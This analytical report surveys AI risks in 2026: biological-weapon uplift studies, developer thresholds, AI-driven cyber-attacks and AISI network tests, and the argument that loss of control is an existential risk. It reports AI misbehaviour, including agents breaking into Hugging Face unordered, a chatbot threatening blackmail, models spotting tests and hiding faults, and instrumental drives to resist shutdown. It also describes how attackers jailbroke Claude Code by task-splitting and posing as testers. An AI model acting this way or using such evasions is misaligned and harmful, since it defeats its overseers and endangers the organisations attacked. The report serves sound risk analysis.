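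A low chance of success does not by itself show that uplift from AI is small, because modest gains at each step could multiply. By the same arithmetic, if AI raised the chance at every step from 50 to 70 per cent, about the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated, the chance of completing all seven would rise to about 8 per cent, ten times as high. These numbers are only illustrations, and Olvera doubts that AI helps much with most of the steps. Hong and colleagues also saw no such accumulation of gains across their three core tasks.

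In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio make the best recent case that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach, and they object that the term covers very different skills. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing a new kind of failure can take years of experience. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, which many students already have.

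The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the group without language models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. But only nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and suggests that bad advice caused some of those failures. In one task, people first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The trial counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent. Counting all 56 had given a rate about half as high,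 which made the laboratory stage look harder than it was.

This weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, at least in that task. It does not refute the claim, since 17 of the 29 still failed, and those who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poor questions better, and they think a new trial might find more uplift. Researchers could test the explanation by giving one group written instructions that experts had checked. If those novices still failed, better advice from a model would probably not help them much.

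No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. The newest human trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), covered only planning. Novices had five hours to write a plan using either a test version of the Beam model or Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. The developers concluded that neither gave novices material uplift, but they acknowledge that the study was small, that an extreme result affected the comparison, and that the results were not statistically significant. Comparing two models with each other is also a poor way to measure what either adds beyond internet access.

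A METR author wants laboratory trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Trials with experts would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define in research that nobody has done before.

### What the developers' thresholds mean

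AI companies have set thresholds without waiting for such trials. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. A company may treat a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule this out, so the rating does not prove that the model could help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry means that a model could meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background create a known threat. OpenAI first applied the rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could do this. The rating is compatible with the laboratory trial, which did not rule out substantial uplift.

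Anthropic has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, on the grounds that it still has weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2, after asking teams of experts to use the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mythos 5.2 seems to save experts a lot of time, but it doesn't yet give them good plans.

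In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that the company does not say what score would have triggered CB-2. Without that number, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic applies the same standard to each new model.

### Who checks the developers

Developers do most of the checking themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. But Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the company's thresholds, and it can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the threshold for novel weapons.

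Anthropic also controls the safeguards. The public version of its model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model. Approved organisations can use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, as Mythos 5.2. Blocking too many requests hinders researchers who use the same knowledge to develop medicines. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor and is equally well protected.

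Such safeguards can fail without outsiders noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap that the company disclosed in its August report. Anthropic has also warned prospective investors that its protections might "fail to operate as intended", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

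In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). This suggests that trained users deserve as much attention as novices, though "could support" does not mean that the scientists wanted a weapon or that Claude helped them significantly.

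A company that hosts its own model can at least block an account or tighten the safeguards when it learns of a problem. It cannot do either for a model people have already downloaded, so METR's author would not rely on trials after release for such models.

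## AI in cyber-attack and cyber-defence

Most cyber-attacks require no physical work, so an AI agent with a network connection can carry out much of an attack itself. Researchers can test this by building an imitation network for the agent to attack. Making a biological weapon, by contrast, takes laboratory work that a language model cannot do for its user. The evidence about cyber-attack is therefore more direct than the evidence about biology, and it has also changed faster.

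### The stages of an attack and the kinds of harm

Attackers targeting an organisation's network usually begin with reconnaissance, finding out which machines they can reach from the internet and what software those machines run. They then get in by exploiting a flaw in the software or tricking an employee into giving away a password. At first they may control only one unimportant machine, so they look for other passwords and badly configured accounts that let them move through the network and gain more control over it. Finally, they copy files, encrypt them for ransom, or shut systems down. Throughout the attack, they have to avoid being noticed by the network's defenders.

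AI can speed up each of these stages. Canada's cybersecurity agency warned in November 2026 that attackers' AI tools can link several stages and run them against many targets at once, according to Daily Sabah's *Canada says govt networks likely hit by AI-powered cyberattacks*. In tests, the best models now go from a first foothold to control of a whole network without human help. There is much less public evidence on whether they can hide from a competent security team. People still usually choose the target and decide what to do with whatever the attack obtains.

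The harm from a cyber-attack depends mostly on its purpose. Spies copy information and leave the systems running. In a theft discovered in 2015, hackers linked to China took the personnel records of about 22 million people from the US government. Criminals mostly want money, but their attacks can also endanger people. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Saboteurs target equipment. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours.

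Cyber-attacks on military command can affect a war directly. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces relied on. An intrusion into nuclear warning or command systems could be far worse, because a government might interpret it as the start of a first strike. No public test of AI seems to cover such systems, so the results below apply mainly to espionage, crime and some kinds of sabotage.

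### The UK's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-known public tests. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed at Cooling Tower,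 but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so its failure was poor evidence that AI could not sabotage machinery.

The test networks had no defenders and little defensive software, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show how well it would perform against good defences.

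The scores also depend on how much computation the testers pay for. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models at different budgets and found that each tenfold increase in computation brought roughly the same improvement, with no plateau. An attacker with more money than the testers could therefore get better results from the same model.

AISI measures the speed of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate gives almost a threefold increase and the second almost a sixfold one. Mythos Preview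 and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a new one.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives several reasons for caution about its results. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the best models complete nearly all of them, so the tasks are too short to show where those models would fail. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It also capped computation at a low level to keep the models comparable, which understates what they can do. Leaving out any single model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI does not offer the estimate as a forecast, and the estimate does not measure success against defended networks.

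### A harder network

AISI next spent five months building Zero Energy, a network that would be harder to take over. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that watches for attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no route that the designers planted for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

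In results that AISI published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests.

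A mistake in the router's configuration made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords. The testers had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. Attackers often move between machines by stealing such secrets. Nobody was watching the network or trying to remove the intruder, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking requests were off.

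The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models, which might do better with more computation, better tools or a skilled person guiding them. But the results don't set a minimum for real attacks, where the models could do worse because a company's security team might notice the intruder in the first hour.

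Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber-defence, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He does not think the test proves that they can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. Many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, so the models could break into some of them even if they would fail against the best defenders.

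### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Models at the lower rating, High, need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

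GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get the higher rating. OpenAI announced that it "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" (quoted in Goryachev, 2026). The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Astra still failed more than 60 per cent of the challenges.

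AISI's researchers thought Zero Energy supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The test fits the second part of OpenAI's definition quite well, since the models received a goal and worked out the attack themselves. It is debatable whether a network with a faulty router and no defenders counts as "hardened". The rating also describes what a model can do without safeguards, but members of the public using Astra through OpenAI would encounter safeguards.

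### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got around Claude's safeguards by breaking the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

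Several security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account, and the hackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its work. The share of work done by AI is also hard to interpret, because choosing one target may matter more than running a thousand automated scans.

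The security company Gambit reported that one unidentified attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government bodies and steal sensitive records, according to IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026). If Gambit is right, AI let one person do what might otherwise have taken a team. But Gambit sells protection against such attacks, and some of the bodies it named, including Mexico's electoral institute, denied being breached.

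By autumn 2026, victims were reporting AI attacks themselves. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and took several applications offline. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites reports that payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements were disrupted for more than ten days. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but would not name it. Politico identified it as ARTEX, software that connects several AI agents to a language model of the user's choice and directs them against a target.

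Canada announced on 30 November that attackers who appeared to be using AI had got into government networks and breached a system companies use to apply for export permits, including permits for military goods (Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*). The same day, the British prime minister said AI tools had enabled an attack on the government department that pays pensions and benefits.

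These cases show that AI-assisted attacks now disrupt governments. They are weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed, because none of the three governments has published enough to show whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. Hackers broke into government systems long before language models existed, and an old, unpatched flaw might have been enough.

### The Five Eyes warning

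On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They expected AI to improve defence "over time", but thought it was already making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated.

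The three-page statement has few details. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* notes that it mostly repeats standard advice, such as patching software quickly and keeping systems off the internet unless they need to be there. CyberScoop adds that the agencies cited no secret sources for their conclusion, so readers must take the prediction partly on the agencies' authority. The prediction is also hard to score because the agencies did not specify what would count as a transformation. Still, the Zero Energy results surprised AISI, an example of models exceeding expert expectations within six months of the warning.

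### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The offence-defence balance is whether a technology makes attack or defence relatively easier. In cybersecurity the answer is not obvious, because attackers can use an AI model to find and exploit a flaw, and the software's owner can use the same model to find and repair it. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the repair reaches all the software's users.

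If attackers are the first to find a flaw in software, they can use it until the owner discovers it, writes a repair and gets people to install it. If the owner finds it before releasing the software, attackers gain nothing. If the owner finds it after release, publishing the repair also gives a clue to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Attackers then race to exploit the flaw before users install the repair.

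Suppose customers take 30 days to install a security patch and attackers need 20 days to work out an attack from it. Customers are then vulnerable for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, customers are vulnerable for 29 days, and they would have to install the patch within 11 days to get back to ten. So AI can help attackers even when the software's owner finds every flaw first, unless customers also install patches faster.

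Optimists about defence expect system owners to gain in the long run because they have better access to their own systems. While an attacker often has to work from outside, owners can give a model the source code and test everything before release. AISI tried this on its own research platform and found a weakness that an attacker could have reached only by combining five steps. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Each repair also protects against everyone who might have used the flaw. AI companies can give defenders a head start too. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions, after many had complained that AI models refused their requests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*).

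This argument assumes that owners remove flaws faster than they add new ones. That is plausible for a large company that checks every change with a frontier model, but less plausible for an organisation that uses AI to write much more code than before and checks little of it. Also, only owners who maintain their software gain this advantage, and many systems run on programs that nobody repairs any more.

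Some people worry that over the next few years attackers will adopt AI faster than ordinary organisations can change their habits, even if defenders may win eventually. An attacker needs only one way in and can try again after a mistake, whereas a hospital that installs a faulty patch may disable its own systems. In June the American cyber agency CISA cut the deadline for government bodies to deal with serious flaws to three days, and the NCSC now wants organisations to do so within hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledges that his advice is not new, which is some reason to doubt that everyone will now follow it.

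The head start may also be short. When AISI compared models on cyber tasks in July 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from mostly 6 to 10 months in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the gap stays the same, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. Haigh expects this during 2027. People who run such a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

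Withdrawing dangerous tools after release does not help much. ARTEX's original page disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but copies remain available (Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026)). Developers would also find it hard to leave hacking skills out of their models, because AISI thinks these skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

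Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how fast repairs can spread, which researchers could measure. If the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack keeps falling faster than the time most organisations take to install the repair, the period before installation is becoming more dangerous. However, an average might not show that large cloud companies are becoming very hard to attack while small firms, local governments and hospitals are becoming easier targets.

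### Attribution and escalation

After an attack, investigators try to identify the attackers from their tools, servers, working hours and habits. This was already difficult. When Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, they planted clues in their software that pointed to North Korea, and researchers needed some time to see through them.

AI can make such clues to an attacker's identity less reliable. If many groups let the same agents choose the methods, their attacks will look alike. A group can also instruct an agent to copy a rival's known habits. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, so finding it on a network is weak evidence of which kind of attacker was there. In some cases, no person may have ordered the attack, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

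AI companies can sometimes help identify who carried out a cyber-attack. Anthropic was able to study the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers used a model that ran on its servers. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no account records to study.

Uncertainty about who launched a cyber-attack makes escalation between states more likely. A government that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back from attacking. The victim may retaliate against the wrong country, which will see this as an unprovoked attack and may respond in kind. A third party could try to start a conflict between two states by imitating one of them. These dangers are greatest in a crisis, when leaders already suspect a particular rival and may feel they cannot wait weeks for an investigation.

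The purpose of an intrusion, like its author, can be unclear. Spies and saboteurs both begin by breaking into a network, gaining privileges and exploring it. A state that finds an intruder in its power grid or missile-warning system may not know whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing to shut the system down. If it assumes the worst, it may strike first. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Cyber tools closely fit the second condition, since a government that buys a model to find flaws in its own networks can also use it to find flaws in a rival's.

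Uncertainty can also restrain governments. Neither the European Commission nor Canada has publicly blamed a state for the autumn attacks, and states have very rarely answered a cyber-attack with military force. But most of those attacks stole information or temporarily interrupted services, so this record is a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond if its warning system failed during a crisis and it could not tell who was responsible.

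## Loss of human control and the argument that it is an existential risk

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no person had ordered the attack, but OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they had done. Loss of control would be worse, because people could no longer stop the system. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) defines it as a situation in which general-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This has never happened, and experts disagree about whether it could.

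*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces the fear of losing control of AI to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a society has destroyed its machines in case they one day came to rule it. Alan Turing later cited the book when he wrote about the same possibility.

### What counts as loss of control

"Extremely costly" and "impossible" describe very different outcomes. If an AI system had spread so widely that people had to shut down much of the internet to remove it, they could still recover, though only after terrible damage. If they could not remove it at all, the situation would last indefinitely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency plans on this difference. It adds that even an irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction, since people might survive in a world whose course they no longer influenced.

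*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, treating control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An early version of one leading chatbot sometimes produced threats to blackmail or hack its users, which its developers had not intended. By this definition they had arguably lost control of it, although they could change or withdraw it at any time. Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes such cases, so it suits an argument about human survival better.

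A weapon malfunction differs from loss of control because a malfunctioning weapon does not resist its operators. A Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, killing two airmen, but it did nothing to stop its crew from switching it off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) similarly notes that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but does not try to spread or to avoid the clean-up. An AI system outside human control might do both, and might plan better than the people trying to contain it.

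In misuse, a person directs an AI system to cause harm, as hackers did in 2025 when they used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The distinction between misuse and loss of control is less clear if someone tells a system to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people might do this out of malice, or because they think AI should have more freedom, perhaps after growing attached to a chatbot. Giving the order would be misuse, and the result would be loss of control once nobody, including the person who gave the order, could regain control of the system.

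Humans could also lose control without any AI system resisting. Suppose that banks, ministries and armies each hand more decisions to AI because it is quick and their rivals are doing the same. Each handover may be sensible on its own. After some years, these organisations may be unable to take the decisions back without falling behind, and few of their staff may remember how to make them. Researchers call this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition, while Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active kind and discuss over-reliance on AI separately.

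*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that writers often conflate losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to influence the world. These writers imply that the first leads to the second, but it is not always clear how. A country could lose control of the software that runs its advertising market and still govern itself well. Anyone who thinks that loss of control threatens humanity therefore has to explain how the first loss would lead to the second.

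### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. By this definition, a world tyranny that could never fall would be an existential catastrophe even if it kept everyone alive. A war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

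Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, counts an event as existential if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. He includes "realistically" because a definition that counted every future anyone could choose, however unlikely, would miss most of what people lose under a permanent tyranny. The tyrant could always choose to free his subjects, so a future in which they are free would still count.

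### The argument in five premises

Bostrom set out the modern argument at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Carlsmith divided it into six premises and put a probability on each. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated it for current training methods in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). With some simplification, the argument runs:

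1. People will build AI that is much more capable than they are and that acts as an agent.
2. Training may give this AI goals that its developers did not intend.
3. For most goals, it helps to keep running and to gain resources.
4. People may not notice or correct the problem in time.
5. The result would be permanent and would affect the whole species.

A system has a "goal" in this sense if it picks actions that tend to bring about some result and changes its approach when something gets in the way. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning. Rendall and colleagues point out that such a system could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile to people. It might harm them as a by-product, for instance by using resources they need.

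### Building AI more capable than people

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI that beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand what it could gain from having power over people, but it need not be superintelligent. In 2021 he gave a 65 per cent chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that, if so, there would be strong incentives to build them.

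Carlsmith expects those incentives mainly because agents are useful. Developers could try to avoid building an agent by dividing the work among several systems. One might propose business plans, a second predict their profits, and a third predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. But he notes that the combination would itself plan like an agent. People could do some of the steps themselves as a check, but they would come under pressure to step aside if they slowed the process down.

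Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, and he thinks they lack the grasp of the physical world that even a cat has. But he expects machines to surpass people eventually by other methods, so if he is right, the danger comes later. Recent results also count against the view that language models cannot sustain a plan. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was typically working for about 15 hours to take over AISI's Zero Energy network. However, a computer network is much more orderly than the physical world LeCun has in mind.

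The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips, for example, has come to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that the slowest step in research holds back the others, and that enormous growth in computing power has brought much smaller gains in what computers can do. Rendall and colleagues, who take runaway improvement seriously, list his article among what may be the strongest arguments against it.

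Carlsmith's argument could still hold if Thorstad is right, because it does not assume rapid self-improvement. AI could gradually pass the best people at important tasks and still end up well ahead of them. Thorstad's objection is more relevant to whether people would have time to react, since slow progress would give them years to study failures in weaker systems.

In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon objects to the concept itself, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. If writers may credit AI with any power that the laws of physics allow, they can invent an answer to any proposed defence, and the discussion makes no progress. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go.

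Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They take Fearon to be discounting the threat, although he says he has no considered views on AI that acts with its own agency. Their reply is right about probability but does not help anyone decide which powers to plan for. Carlsmith's approach answers the complaint better, because researchers can test whether a system beats the best people at engineering or persuasion.

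### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding the outputs they like, which adjusts the system to produce more of them. They do not write its goals directly into its code. One danger is that the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developers want. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

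A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is good. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so the researchers could not have told just by watching which goal the agent had learned.

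Ngo, Chan and Mindermann apply this to more capable systems. A system that understands its training could behave well during training because that earns reward, yet have goals that lead it to act differently elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

One reply to the comparison with evolution is that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to give their systems particular goals. They can test a system in unusual situations and retrain it if they dislike how it behaves. Current models have also learned from vast amounts of human writing and usually understand what people mean by a request. This makes them unlike the AI in Bostrom's thought experiment, which follows an instruction to make paper clips until it has turned the Earth into paper-clip factories.

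A system can understand what people want and still pursue a different goal. Retraining may also hide a bad goal without removing it. In Carlsmith's example, a developer penalises a system for lying. The system may learn not to lie, or only to avoid lies that the developer would detect, and the penalties give it information about which lies those are. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to rule out that retraining has only hidden the problem.

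Carlsmith thinks an AI system's goals do not have to be exactly right, as long as the system never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets. A house-cleaning robot, for example, does not have to share its owner's politics. Developers can also partly control which situations a system meets. The dispute is whether they can reliably prevent unintended power-seeking by systems that understand some situations better than they do.

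### Why survival and resources help with most goals

Most unintended goals do not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. People in the other town might suffer badly, but the harm would be limited to that town. The danger grows if the system breaks into other computers to improve its calculations or stops engineers from disconnecting it from the grid.

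Bostrom, drawing on work by Steve Omohundro, gave a general reason to expect this kind of behaviour. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable, and gains better technology and more resources. Systems with very different final goals would therefore have reason to seek the same means. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

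OpenAI saw a simple version of this behaviour when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. OpenAI had not directly rewarded either team for controlling blocks or ramps. It had not tried to discourage this either, so the experiment is weak evidence about how hard such behaviour is to prevent.

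The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that there is no law that "intelligent agents must turn into ruthless conquistadors". Anthony Zador and LeCun similarly argue that people's desire to dominate comes from their evolutionary history, which AI does not share. Carlsmith replies that the argument does not depend on AI resembling people, because power is useful to an agent whatever its history. He also thinks that people seek more power when it takes little effort to get. Few people would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, for example, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable AI system might be able to get many kinds of power with that little effort.

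This answers the claim that seeking power is a human peculiarity, but whether an AI system has reason to seek power still depends heavily on its goal. A system that only has to translate one page in the next ten seconds gains nothing from making secret copies of itself, while an agent that has to maximise a company's profits for ten years might benefit from doing so. A goal can also rule out certain means, as most people's goals rule out murdering a colleague to get promoted.

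Carlsmith accepts that developers might train AI systems not to consider plans for gaining power, and he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. But he suspects this training would be delicate, because the system would have to plan skilfully and understand how power works, yet consistently pass over a step that would help it. Researchers could test this by giving agents long, open-ended tasks in which breaking a rule would clearly help, and checking whether they still follow the rule in situations unlike those in training.

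### Noticing the problem and correcting it

Weak AI systems will probably misbehave before strong ones do, and they will be worse at hiding it. Carlsmith calls these early failures warning shots. He thinks they would help but might not be enough, because people can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, or fix the behaviour they have seen without fixing its cause. As systems become more capable, they may also get better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so fewer incidents could mean either that the problem is solved or that it is better hidden.

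Some developers might also go ahead despite the warnings, for profit or to keep up with a rival. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, yet emissions kept rising. But he also notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and that people have refrained from human cloning. A frightening failure of AI could likewise lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban.

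The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to restructure their work around it. They also expect organisations to give a system important jobs only after it has done lesser ones reliably, so a system with destructive habits would fail while the stakes were low. Even if an AI's goals are imperfect, companies can add protection by restricting what it may do, monitoring it and building in fail-safes.

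Bengio and colleagues partly support this view. They think loss of control would require an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. An agent that can rent computers, run code and move money has much more opportunity than a customer-service chatbot, and people decide whether to give it those permissions.

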